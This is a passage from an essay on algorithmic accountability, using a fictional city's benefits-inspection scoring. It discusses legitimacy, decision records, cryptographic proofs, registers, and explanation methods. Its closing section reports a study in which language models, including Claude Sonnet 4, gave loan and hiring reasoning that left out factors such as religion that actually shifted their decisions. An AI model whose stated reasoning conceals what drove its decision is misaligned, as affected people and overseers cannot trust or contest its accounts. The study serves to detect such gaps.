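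Her general point is stronger. Reflective equilibrium begins with judgements people already hold. If nearly everyone in the fictional city thought casual workers were a little dishonest, the points for irregular income might seem reasonable to all of them, perhaps even to the cleaner. A defender of Binns could reply that his test concerns what reasonable people could accept, which may differ from what residents believe. But someone has to apply the test, and that person grew up in the same city. The auditors would have the same problem. Benton calls for the expertise of social scientists and philosophers, but otherwise leaves the method of auditing to further research.

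### The threat of algocracy

Binns thinks people may be able to settle whether a model's opacity is acceptable. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is more pessimistic. He uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He is concerned about decisions whose basis people cannot understand even when nobody is hiding it. He sets aside the worry that organisations collect and use personal data covertly, which is mainly about privacy.

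He models his argument on Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If some political outcomes are better than others, and some people are better at identifying them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because the people subject to a procedure need reasons for it that they can understand. Danaher makes a parallel argument about algorithms:

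1. A legitimate decision-making procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon warehouses where an algorithm assigns each item to any shelf with space, so very different products end up side by side. The method is efficient and the workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that governments will gradually become dependent in a similar way as they adopt one useful system after another.

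Danaher thinks a state that coerces people must let them scrutinise the factors behind its choices, though not every technical detail. Knowing only what a system is for, such as picking out likely tax evaders, is too little in his view. This conflicts with Binns's remark about search engines, but the two examples involve different amounts of power. Someone who dislikes a search engine's ranking can try another search engine, while the cleaner has no other benefits office. For decisions like hers, Danaher's requirement is more convincing, and it is close to what a walk-through would provide.

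Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks for less. He uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief among the governed that power is exercised rightfully. Where nobody can explain each output, he suggests that authorities publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and let people get a second look. This might win acceptance, but it does not fully answer Danaher, because people can accept a system that treats them badly.

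Danaher does not want to abolish algorithmic systems, which could catch more tax evaders and perhaps reduce human prejudice. But he doubts that human review would remove the threat, because reviewers may not understand the model either. If only experts can understand it, citizens would be ruled by experts instead of algorithms. A walk-through that only specialists could follow would have the same problem and would not satisfy his first premise.

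Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only by leading to violations of obligations and of the public's rights, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these in the relevant sense. The second claim has little force against present systems like the fictional city's, where officials chose the points and send the inspectors. Those officials remain bound by their obligations however opaque their tools are. The first claim raises the useful question of whose rights opacity violates.

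### An individual right or a public one

An individual right would let the cleaner demand reasons only for her own inspection. The proposal for public walk-throughs needs a public right, so that even a neighbour who has never claimed benefits can demand reasons for the rule.

Binns's argument supports the individual right more directly than the public one, since the bank in his example must justify its decision to the customer it refused. Its reasons must be acceptable to all reasonable people, but that doesn't entitle everyone to hear them. A bank could give each refused customer such a justification in private. To support a public right, Binns would also have to show that a bank and a customer can't reliably judge in private what all reasonable people could accept. That is plausible, but his argument does not establish it.

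Agent-accountability supports a public right against governments, because all citizens are principals and the city acts in their name. It does not apply to Svea Ekonomi, a lender that was never the applicant's agent. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, Waldron also recognises "consumer accountability", in which a power-holder acknowledges that it should consider the views of the people it affects. That would cover a lender, but it gives those people no power to dismiss anyone. Danaher's argument likewise supports a public right only where public authorities make coercive decisions.

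In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Seth Lazar makes the most direct case for a public right that also covers companies. He argues that good results are not normally enough to justify power, and that those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it. He imagines a state that governs well but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it meets these conditions. He argues that this state would not meet them, because citizens cannot enforce limits on officials if they can't tell whether officials are keeping to them. He concludes that reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to check whether the conditions are met. Lazar contrasts this duty to the community with the individual right to explanation defended by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, and regards the two as complementary.

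His example of concentrated power shows why explaining individual decisions is not enough. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could tell its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, and so influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Even with a full explanation of her own score, a defendant could not notice the change.

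## What must be recorded and published before a decision can be retraced?

Outsiders could notice a change like the new definition of fairness in Lazar's example if the company kept every version of its system and the date each took effect. According to *Record Sufficiency*, organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often the step in between, such as which rule they applied. Sometimes the people who build and run a system don't think to record such things, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity".

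The cleaner in the fictional city would run into this problem if she asked a year later why an inspector had visited her. If an official entered her details again, she would get 1 point instead of 3, because her move is no longer recent and the city has since cut the points for irregular income from 2 to 1. The official would see nothing on the screen that explained the inspection.

### The contents of a usable trace

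To explain her score, the official needs her inputs as they stood on the day the computer calculated it, and the source of each one. If her address came from the population register and her wages from the tax office, she has to correct a wrong address with the register and wrong wages with the tax office. The official also needs the version of the points table in force that day. The intermediate results, here the points for each factor, make it possible to find the error if the total is wrong.

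Staff may type in data, override a flag or skip a visit. Cobbe and colleagues consider it essential to record what actually happened, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure.

The trace should also name the legal authority for each step, such as the regulation that lets the city score people on their wages and the official who has the power to order an inspection. In English administrative law, an official named by law to make a decision may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. If that official approved every flag within two seconds, the times in the log would suggest that the computer had made the decisions.

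The reasons for design choices belong in a file about the whole system, since they are the same for all 10,000 recipients. Cobbe and colleagues suggest keeping minutes, consultants' reports, the reasons for using one measure as a stand-in for another, and the options the designers rejected. This file is the most useful part of the trace for debating normative assumptions. No computer can log these reasons automatically, because the program adds 2 points for irregular income whether the city chose that number based on evidence, a consultant's template or a compromise in a meeting.

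### Three accounts of what to keep

Engineers use "traceability" for the links between parts of a project, such as between a requirement and the test that checks it. One technical definition, cited in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), also covers whether each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Joshua Kroll writes that traceability requires people to be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, so that they can understand why it behaves as it does. Kroll derived requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the available tools and found gaps. According to *From Principles to Practice* (2024), the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have documentation of their development and to be able to log events automatically as they run.

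Cobbe and colleagues start from English administrative law, in which judges mostly ask whether an official followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. One test is whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can often apply such tests without understanding a model's calculation. For example, a list of the model's inputs is enough to reveal an irrelevant one. Their framework divides an automated decision process into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and twelve steps, from procurement to disclosure. At each step, the organisation should work out who may have to answer to whom and keep information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to that audience. They do not prescribe a format, and they warn against recording everything.

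*Record Sufficiency*, by Amadeus Brandes, proposes a format for recording a single decision. A sufficient record is true and lets a reader explain the result, see its limits, derive it again and challenge it. Brandes argues that the record must answer ten questions, because leaving any one unanswered makes at least one of those four uses impossible.

Brandes also tried the questions on real records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account, and a public database collects their statements. Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms, had a language model grade the answers, and then checked the grades. The table shows the number of full answers next to what the fictional city might write about the cleaner.

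| Question | The city's answer about the cleaner | Full answers in 25 real statements |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | The scoring program proposed her for an inspection | 7 |
| Why was the matter still open? | Nobody knew whether the city had overpaid her | 0 |
| What material did the decider use? | Her address, wage and appointment records | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | The program, without review by an official | 25 |
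| Which rule applied, and how? | Points table, version 3: 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 7 |
| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | One home inspection within 30 days | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | That the city overpaid her or that she did anything wrong | 0 |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | Her address and wage records are correct | 1 |
| Can someone derive the result again? | Yes, from the points table and her three records | 0 |
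| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | At the appeals office, over wrong data or a misapplied rule | 0 |

The sample is small and concerns content moderation, and a stricter reading of the grading rule would reduce each 7 to 1. Still, the platforms did badly on what a person needs in order to object. In 18 statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. One platform entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. None gave a way to challenge the decision, although the law requires platforms to include one in the notice they send to the user.

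The city's answers are much better, but the last one leaves the cleaner nowhere to argue that irregular work should not count against her.

The three accounts mostly complement each other. The cleaner needs a record of her own case, while someone who wants to debate the points table needs the system's history, which both Kroll and Cobbe and colleagues would preserve. The accounts differ on when the record of an individual decision should be put together. Under Cobbe and colleagues' framework, reviewers generally assemble it from records made at several stages, whereas Brandes wants a single record made at the moment of the decision. Brandes cites the rule in US administrative law that courts judge an agency by the grounds it gave when it acted. This rule is a good argument for the single record, because a city that explains itself only after a complaint can come up with better reasons than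 it had at the time.

No record format can prevent falsification. Brandes rewrote a fictional record so that a disputed decision appeared unanimous, and the altered version passed every automatic check. Detecting the change would require a second record written by someone the decision-maker does not control. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records, in one case by changing them in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards.

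### Following data across organisations

A trace can be accurate and complete without showing what caused a mistake. Suppose one of the cleaner's colleagues works steady hours, but the agency pays her February wages in March. The tax office records no income for February and double for March. The city's program then gives her 2 points for irregular income, even though the city's own records contain no error.

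*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording how data moved between systems before a decision and what the decision set off afterwards. In the colleague's case, such a record would trace the data back through the tax office to the agency's payroll. It would also show whether the city had shared its list of flagged people with the housing office. If it had, a correction at the benefits office would not help her until it reached the housing office too.

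This requires cooperation from organisations that may have no dealings with the decision subject. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want authorities to be able to audit their suppliers or compel them to provide information. It is also still hard to know where such chains fail in practice. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's published code, notes that earlier research described what should be traceable but did not map where tracing fails in a large, deployed recommender system.

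### What recomputation needs

The most direct way to check a trace is to recompute the result from the same inputs and published rule. For the cleaner this is a simple sum, but the points table has to be precise enough to give one answer. Suppose she moved on 1 April and the computer scored her on 29 September, 181 days later. She has 3 points and gets an inspection if "recent" means within six months, but has 2 points and no inspection if it means within 180 days. A table that lists only "recent move" is not enough to recompute the score, so the city has to publish its definitions too.

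Larger systems need more records. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that a program's behaviour can depend on the time, the hardware, the files present and the other software running on the same machine. Anyone who wants to repeat the run must know these conditions or have a program that does not depend on them. If a program makes random choices, its designers can have it derive all of them from a single starting number, called a seed. Anyone with the seed can then repeat the run exactly.

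A matching result shows that the outcome follows from the inputs and the rule, but not that the inputs were true or the rule acceptable. A mismatch can reveal an error that software overlooks. In one of Brandes's fictional records, a rule marks a change to a clinical trial's main outcome as important if the change came after the trial began enrolling patients. The system marked a change as important even though the recorded dates showed that it came before enrollment began. The record passed all the automatic checks, but a reader who applied the rule to the dates would find the mistake.

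### Why published source code is not enough

If an authority publishes its source code, the instructions that its programmers wrote, even experts will find it hard to predict what the program will do by reading it. Kroll and colleagues add that when a model learns from data, the code contains only the learning method, not the rule learned from the data. Some systems also revise their rule after every decision, so any published version is immediately out of date.

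People cannot tell from reading code, however clear it is, whether anyone used it. Many US jurisdictions require officials to certify voting software before polling stations may use it, but in many cases polling stations have run newer, uncertified versions because of pressure to add functions or fix faults. A voter who studied the certified code would not have seen the version in use at those polling stations.

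Random choices make the problem worse. Suppose the fictional city can afford 1,000 inspections. It visits all 600 people with more than 3 points and draws lots for the remaining 400 visits among the 800 people with exactly 3. The code describes a fair draw, but the cleaner cannot tell whether the draw or an official selected her, because a fair draw could have picked her too. An official could also rerun the program until a friend's name dropped off the list.

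Kroll and colleagues found the same weakness in the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Its software appeared to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw. Some applicants suspect that the government favours certain people, and winners may face reprisals at home as supposed collaborators. Publishing the code would not disprove these suspicions, because it would not show that a particular draw was fair.

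The points table involves no chance, so the cleaner can recompute her own score. But she cannot tell whether the city secretly exempted a councillor's cousin, or whether an official chose a target and then added points for a postcode, sex and birth month that fit only that person.

### Sealed envelopes and zero-knowledge proofs

She lacks what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, the guarantee that an organisation announces its rules and applies them consistently in every case. The organisation must fix each rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, and nobody with an interest in the outcome may control any random choice. Kroll and colleagues propose two cryptographic tools that provide evidence of procedural regularity without exposing private data.

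A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The city runs its program and a secret key through a mathematical function to produce a short string of characters, which it publishes in a newspaper on 1 January. The string reveals nothing about the program. If a dispute arises in June, the city hands over the program and the key, and anyone with both can check that they match the string. Finding a different program that also matches is practically impossible, so the city cannot pass off another program as the original. It could refuse to hand over the program or claim to have lost the key, but a court could then infer that the program would have hurt the city's case.

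A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which one is red. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls had the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

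Kroll and colleagues combine the two tools. For each recipient, the city would publish sealed envelopes containing the rule, her data and her result, along with a proof that applying the rule to her data gives that result. Anyone could check the proofs for all 10,000 recipients and confirm that the city used the same sealed rule each time, without learning anyone's wage or address. The city could give the cleaner the keys to her own envelopes so she could check the facts inside. For the draw, it could take the seed from a public roll of dice or combine numbers from several sources, including a number chosen by each recipient.

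This protects only the calculation. The proof still works if the city seals a false address, and it does not stop an inspector from visiting someone the program never flagged. Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that a consistently applied rule may be bad policy. If the rule stays sealed, the public learns that the city applied the same rule to everyone but cannot debate it. A public walk-through therefore works best if the city publishes the rule and seals the personal data.

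### What algorithm registers contain

Algorithm registers are much simpler records that describe systems but do not document individual decisions. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it in *Bureaucratic Silences*. They counted features such as users, status and developers, then coded the descriptions for what they disclosed about the algorithm, the administrative process around it and the discretion left to staff. The first author did the initial coding, and the team resolved disagreements by discussion but did not measure agreement between coders. The counts are therefore more reliable than the interpretations, and neither can show how the systems work in practice.

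The entries came from 42 organisations, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About 44% of the systems were in development and 39% in production. Government bodies had built 43.3% themselves and obtained 38.1% from outside vendors. Of the systems, 21.4% used personal information, while the entries for another 24.4%, or about 100 systems, did not specify their data practices.

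Das and colleagues also found that 86.3% of the systems were for government employees to operate, but these systems can still affect the public. For example, the border agency's staff use a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It uses 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry has almost no information on how officers review the results, so a traveller cannot tell whether a match is only a hint or triggers a mandatory check.

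The register fields that Das and colleagues list include a system's name, purpose, users, data sources, developer and results. None of them records the rule, its threshold, its version or a way to object, so nobody could retrace a decision from an entry. The register is most useful as an index where people can find out which authority to ask for more. An index has to be complete, though, and Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a much-criticised tool for processing visa applications, under that name. They also saw few completed impact assessments, which a government directive requires for automated decision systems. Another study they cite found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

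### Privacy, gaming and cost

The public can follow the steps of the algorithm without seeing individual traces, which should not be published because they contain private details such as the cleaner's wages and address. The cleaner can have her own trace, an auditor can examine all the traces in confidence, and everyone else can have the rule, the reasons for it, overall statistics and the proofs.

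That reply covers publication but not storage. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records could harm vulnerable people if they leaked, and might attract interest from police or surveillance programmes. They recommend strict access controls, encryption, a log of everyone who consults the records, and keeping only what a likely reviewer would need. But keeping less can leave reviewers without data they need. The auditors of the Dutch student-grant rule needed figures from the national statistics office to measure a disadvantage that the rule's own inputs did not reveal.

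Organisations also fear gaming. If tax evaders know which entries on a tax return arouse suspicion, they will avoid them, and those entries will no longer help to identify evasion. Kroll and colleagues accept this as a reason for some secrecy, but note that the risk depends on how easily people can change a factor and how closely it relates to what the organisation wants to find. In the fictional city, someone who hides earnings could easily keep every appointment, which would make missed appointments useless as a clue, but hardly anyone would give up a job with irregular hours to avoid an inspection. The Finnish applicant could not have changed his age or first language to get credit, so the risk of gaming would have been a poor reason to hide those factors.

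If a factor must stay secret, the city can seal a record of it in advance and open that record for a court. The city can also inspect some people at random. It needs to do this anyway to estimate how many overpayments it misses, and knowing the points table would not help anyone avoid being picked.

The practical burden is harder to judge in general. Cobbe and colleagues mention vast storage requirements and add that records may be too detailed for reviewers to use. Kroll and colleagues call full verification of a program expensive and concede that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, but they expect much better results from building accountability in at the start than from adding it later. A later project, *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, applied similar tools to secret surveillance orders by US courts. Judges, law enforcement and companies would publish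 commitments to their actions, prove that they had behaved consistently and calculate overall statistics without revealing individual cases. The designers reported that the cryptography ran efficiently.

For a table with three factors, the computing required is a weak excuse for not keeping a record. The work takes more of people's time, because someone has to write down why the city chose 2 points and what the cleaner can do about it. Staff in a hurry may paste in the same text every time. Repeated text appeared even in a set of template-generated example records that Brandes had published earlier, where a dispute over a data label and a decision to admit a piece of software had identical instructions for how to challenge them.

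## Can the steps of a machine-learning system be followed?

The fictional city's three factors and their points would fit on an index card. Suppose the city replaces them with a model that a learning algorithm has fitted to past inspections, using 40 facts about each recipient. The computer still carries out definite steps, which the city can record. But the record may be much longer, and individual lines may mean nothing to the cleaner.

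### Four walk-throughs

| System | The cleaner's trace | A typical line |
|---|---|---|
| Points table | 3 lookups, a sum and a comparison | Irregular income: 2 points |
| Small decision tree | 3 yes-or-no questions | Has she moved in the past six months? Yes |
| Ensemble of 500 trees | About 5,000 yes-or-no questions and a count of votes | Tree 212, question 7: did she earn more than €1,140 in March? No |
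| Neural network | 14,100 multiplications, plus additions | Multiply 0.83 by −0.27 and add the result to the total for unit 52 |

In a decision tree, each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The city could redraw its points table as a tree with questions about irregular income, then missed appointments, then a recent move. The cleaner's answers are yes, no and yes, so she gets an inspection. The tree makes it easier to see that at a threshold of 3, any two of the three marks are enough, so it never changes the decision that a missed appointment is worth 2 points and a move only 1.

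Each extra level of questions can double the number of paths. A tree three questions deep has at most 8 paths, and one 16 questions deep has at most 65,536. The cleaner would answer at most 16 questions, so she could read her own path, but a member of the public judging the whole rule would have to read every path.

An ensemble combines many trees, each trained a little differently. In a common version, the trees vote. Suppose 290 of the 500 trees vote to inspect the cleaner. Anyone can read a single tree, but no single tree is the reason for her inspection, because a majority would still vote to inspect her without it.

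In the neural network, 40 inputs feed 100 units, which feed another 100, which feed one output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is positive. Even for this very small network, the cleaner's trace would fill 282 pages at 50 multiplications a page. Every line would be correct, and anyone with the weights and her data could recompute the result. But she can't sensibly object to multiplying 0.83 by a weight of −0.27. Unit 52 may not correspond to any fact about her, and nobody can tell her why the weight is −0.27 rather than −0.25, because nobody at the city chose it.

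A rule such as "Irregular income: 2 points" is both a step in a calculation and a policy that an official can defend. As models grow, their steps gradually stop being policies that anyone could defend in this way, although the calculation remains just as definite.

### Inscrutable and non-intuitive rules

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people can't make sense of them by inspection. At minimum, they say, understanding a model means being able to work out in one's head what it would do with a given input. Four mathematical properties affect how hard that is. In a linear model, the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. In a monotonic model, raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, and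 a model's dimensionality is the number of variables it uses. The city's points total is linear and monotonic in three variables, and the only jump comes at the threshold. An ensemble might count longer working hours against a person up to 20 hours a week, in their favour from 20 to 25, and not at all if they haven't moved.

A non-intuitive rule may be readable, but nobody can sensibly explain why it works. The online lenders in Binns's example use such a rule when they score people on their use of capital letters. Suppose the city found that people who log in to its benefits website on Sundays are overpaid more often, and gave them 2 points. The cleaner could check the sum in seconds and still not know what to say about it. Sunday logins might be a sign of irregular working weeks or a coincidence in last year's data.

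Selbst and Barocas argue that an inscrutable model needs a sensible description of its rules, while a non-intuitive one needs an explanation of why the rules are what they are. In their view, both the law and technical research have concentrated almost entirely on description. Restricting models to factors that cause the outcome wouldn't necessarily help, because the causes of human behaviour can be as intricate and surprising as any correlation. Like Cobbe and colleagues, they want developers to document how they built the model.

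According to Selbst and Barocas, people usually rely on intuition to get from a description of a rule to a judgement about it. Intuition works for obviously good or bad factors, such as first language in the Finnish credit scoring case, but it works badly for the patterns that make machine learning most valuable, which are real but hadn't occurred to anyone. This weakens the claim that following a rule's steps reveals the normative assumptions in them, even when the rule is short enough to fit on an index card.

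### Explanations produced afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, without following the model's own calculation. Many such methods change the inputs and watch what happens to the output. Suppose the city's new model estimates the chance that a recipient is overpaid and flags anyone above 10%. For people who otherwise resemble the cleaner, it gives these estimates:

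| | No recent move | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 2% | 4% |
| Irregular income | 6% | 14% |

The cleaner has both marks, so her estimate is 14%.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, usually the smallest, that would have changed the result. The city could tell her, "If you had not moved, we would not have flagged you." This is true, since her estimate would have been 6%. But the city could equally have said, "If your income had been regular, we would not have flagged you." Which change is smaller depends on how the city compares a change of address with a change in wages. If the city mentions only the move, she never learns that her irregular income counted against her. Neither statement justifies scoring people on whether they have moved or how regular their income is.

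LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains a model's estimate for one person by fitting a simple weighted sum to its estimates for invented people who resemble her. It chooses the weights that best reproduce those estimates. If LIME counts all four cells of the table equally, it gives irregular income a weight of 7 percentage points and a recent move a weight of 5. If it leaves out the person with neither mark, who resembles the cleaner least, the weights become 10 and 8. The explanation therefore depends on how closely someone decides the invented people must resemble her.

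SHAP uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. It starts from a comparison case, changes one fact at a time until the case matches the cleaner's, and averages each fact's contribution over every possible order. Suppose the comparison is someone with neither mark, at 2%. Irregular income adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, which averages 7. The move adds 2 or 8, which averages 5. Together, the averages equal the 12-point difference between 2% and 14%. With all 40 facts there would be more than a trillion combinations, so software often has to estimate the averages.

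The points depend heavily on the comparison case. If the city compares the cleaner with another casual worker who hasn't moved, the move gets 8 points and irregular income gets none. Both sets of figures are correct, but a city that wanted to avoid an argument about casual work would prefer the second set.

Weights of 7 and 5 also don't show how irregular income and a move interact. Irregular income alone adds 4 points and a move alone adds 2, but together they add 12. The model rates casual workers who move as much more suspicious than the separate scores would imply, and the cleaner might want to challenge that. Some extensions of SHAP report such interactions, but their explanations are longer.

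### What an odd explanation proves

Even an incomplete explanation might help if it revealed something absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues examined how much this can help someone overturn a decision. They trained a decision tree 16 levels deep on data about German loan applicants. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted them if they had asked for 1,382. The explanation method LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight of 0.0614, which also meant that asking for more improved the applicant's chances.

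Most people would expect the opposite, so the model has probably made a mistake. But the mistake may be the approval at 1,382, in which case the applicant has no grounds for complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that this limit applies generally to counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors, which looks for a short rule that is almost always enough to settle similar cases. When such an explanation conflicts with a correct intuition, it shows at most that the model is wrong about the applicant's case or a similar one.

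A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows why. Each applicant has a number between 0 and 1 that is also her true chance of repaying. The bank wants to lend to everyone above 0.5, but its faulty model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.26. She thinks it absurd that such a small difference should matter and concludes, correctly, that the model is faulty. But her chance of repaying is only 20%, so refusing her was correct by the bank's own standard.

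Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a contract. An applicant with an exceptionally high income may be less likely to repay because the income comes from unstable self-employment.

Using a readable model does not solve this problem. Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a decision tree with only three levels and looked at the rule behind one refusal, which was to refuse anyone whose current account had a certain status and who wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months. The data showed that this applicant was a good risk, but nobody could have learned that from the rule.

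Their result concerns people who want decisions about themselves reversed. An error somewhere near their case is more useful to a regulator, who could tell a bank to fix a model that rewards people for asking for more money, regardless of which decisions were wrong.

### Three kinds of better evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence, none of which requires anyone to follow the model's calculation.

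One is predictive multiplicity, which means that models with about the same overall accuracy disagree about the same person. This can happen because developers make some arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the training. Suppose the city trains 100 such models and 60 of them flag the cleaner. Then 40 models are wrong about her if flagging her is correct by the city's own standard, and 60 are wrong if it is not. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the minimum is the share of models that flag her or the share that do not, whichever is smaller, assuming that her data are accurate.

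A person who learned that 40 of 100 equally good models would not have flagged her could reasonably ask for a second look. If only 5 of them had differed, the city could reply that it is probably right. However, 100 models trained on the same flawed data may share the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Incorrect inputs are another kind. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to see the data held about them and to have "what-if" access, which lets them query the model with a limited number of alternative inputs. The cleaner's colleague, whose agency paid her February wages in March, could enter the wages under the months she earned them and see whether the flag disappeared. If it did, the city would have to question its own model to reject her objection.

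The remaining kind is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model never considered. If a program flags a student's essay for cheating, she might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that considering extra facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as each prediction is the best possible one given the available facts. Decision-makers rarely have a model that can process handwritten notes, so the student has to persuade a person that her notes matter.

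All this would cost money, and answering what-if queries might reveal business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without such evidence the right to contest a decision could become meaningless, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. But they assume that both sides want the correct result. Someone who hides earnings from the city could use what-if queries to find out which answers avoid an inspection, which is a good reason to limit the number of queries.

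### The case for interpretable models in government

If many models predict equally well, an authority can choose between them on other grounds, such as whether people can read them. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, as with a short points table.

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) recommends that public bodies prefer such models to black boxes. Like Johnson, she uses Bovens's definition of accountability. In the public sector, algorithms mostly advise officials rather than replace them, so somebody has to account both for the algorithm's output and for what the official did with it. An official who doesn't understand why a score is high can't supervise the system properly or explain a decision to the citizen concerned. Busuioc also treats a model as a black box if its supplier keeps it secret, so even a three-line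 points table would count as one if the vendor refused to disclose it.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, also reject post-hoc explanations as a substitute, calling them "fool's gold". But they warn that an interpretable model may be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and want policymakers to face that trade-off openly.

A simpler model can be at least as accurate as a more complex one. On the German loan data, the three-level tree from Freiesleben and colleagues classified 73.0% of applicants correctly, compared with 68.0% for the 16-level tree. It also refused 7.1% of the creditworthy applicants, while the deeper tree refused 26.4%. But this is weak evidence that readable models can match the best complex ones. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let the deep tree overfit, so it learned chance patterns in its training data. They tested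 both trees on only 200 people, and since 70% of applicants were good risks, approving everyone would have been more accurate than using the deep tree. A carefully built ensemble might have done better than either tree.

An authority can train both a readable and an unreadable model on its own data and compare their accuracy. Suppose the fictional city can make 1,400 inspections and finds 350 overpayments with its points table, while a neural network would find 380. Keeping the table would mean missing 30 more overpayments and making 30 more mistaken inspections. Residents can sensibly debate whether being able to read the rule justifies those errors.

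### The case that reliability is enough

Some people would say that a readable model is not worth a loss of accuracy. Doctors prescribe certain drugs because trials have shown that they help, even though nobody fully understands how they work. On this view, a model that has passed equally good tests deserves the same trust, and insisting on a readable one means harming people for the sake of a nicer explanation. Huang and Grote describe a division of labour between experts and the public that rests on a similar idea.

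There is also evidence that human judgement can make good predictions worse. Selbst and Barocas quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on studies in which people overruled a formula's score because they thought they knew more about the case, and were wrong more often than not. An official who can read the model may feel more confident about ignoring it.

The comparison with drugs works best where everyone agrees on the outcome and somebody can measure it. If a scan appears to show a tumour, for example, a later biopsy can usually confirm whether there is one. The city, however, can check only the people it inspects, and residents may dispute what counts as an overpayment. Reliability figures also don't settle who should bear the mistakes. A neural network that finds 30 more overpayments might do so by sending even more inspectors to casual workers. The city could discover that by counting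 inspections, without reading the network, but it would find it harder to identify which part of the rule was responsible. Preferring interpretable models therefore seems reasonable for decisions like the city's, unless the loss in accuracy is large.

### Written reasoning as a trace

The city might avoid this problem by giving the cleaner's file to a language model and asking it whether to inspect her. The model would write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences, known as a chain of thought, before giving its answer. She could read every step and object to any of them, but the text would be a usable trace only if it included the factors that actually produced the decision.

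Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this on seven language models that decided on job interviews, loans and university places. They had another language model suggest facts that might influence a decision, such as gender or a formal writing style, and produce two versions of each application meant to differ only in that fact. A fact counted as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain and the tested model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

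Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, rejected one and approved the other. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, describing it as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

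All seven models had hidden influences on at least one task. Those related to gender favoured women, and those related to race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Most of the hidden influences shifted the approval rate by 2 to 6 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim that every influence is unfair, and they acknowledge that the rewritten applications may sometimes have differed in more than the intended fact. To check their method, they instructed one model to follow certain biases secretly and others openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and classified none of the open ones as secret.

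An applicant who read only her own refusal would have seen a sensible paragraph about debt, and would have needed the other version of her application to see what was missing. Asking the model what would have changed its answer is not a reliable alternative. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayne and others, which found that language models cannot reliably identify the smallest change to an input that would have changed their decision. They tend to change too much or too little.

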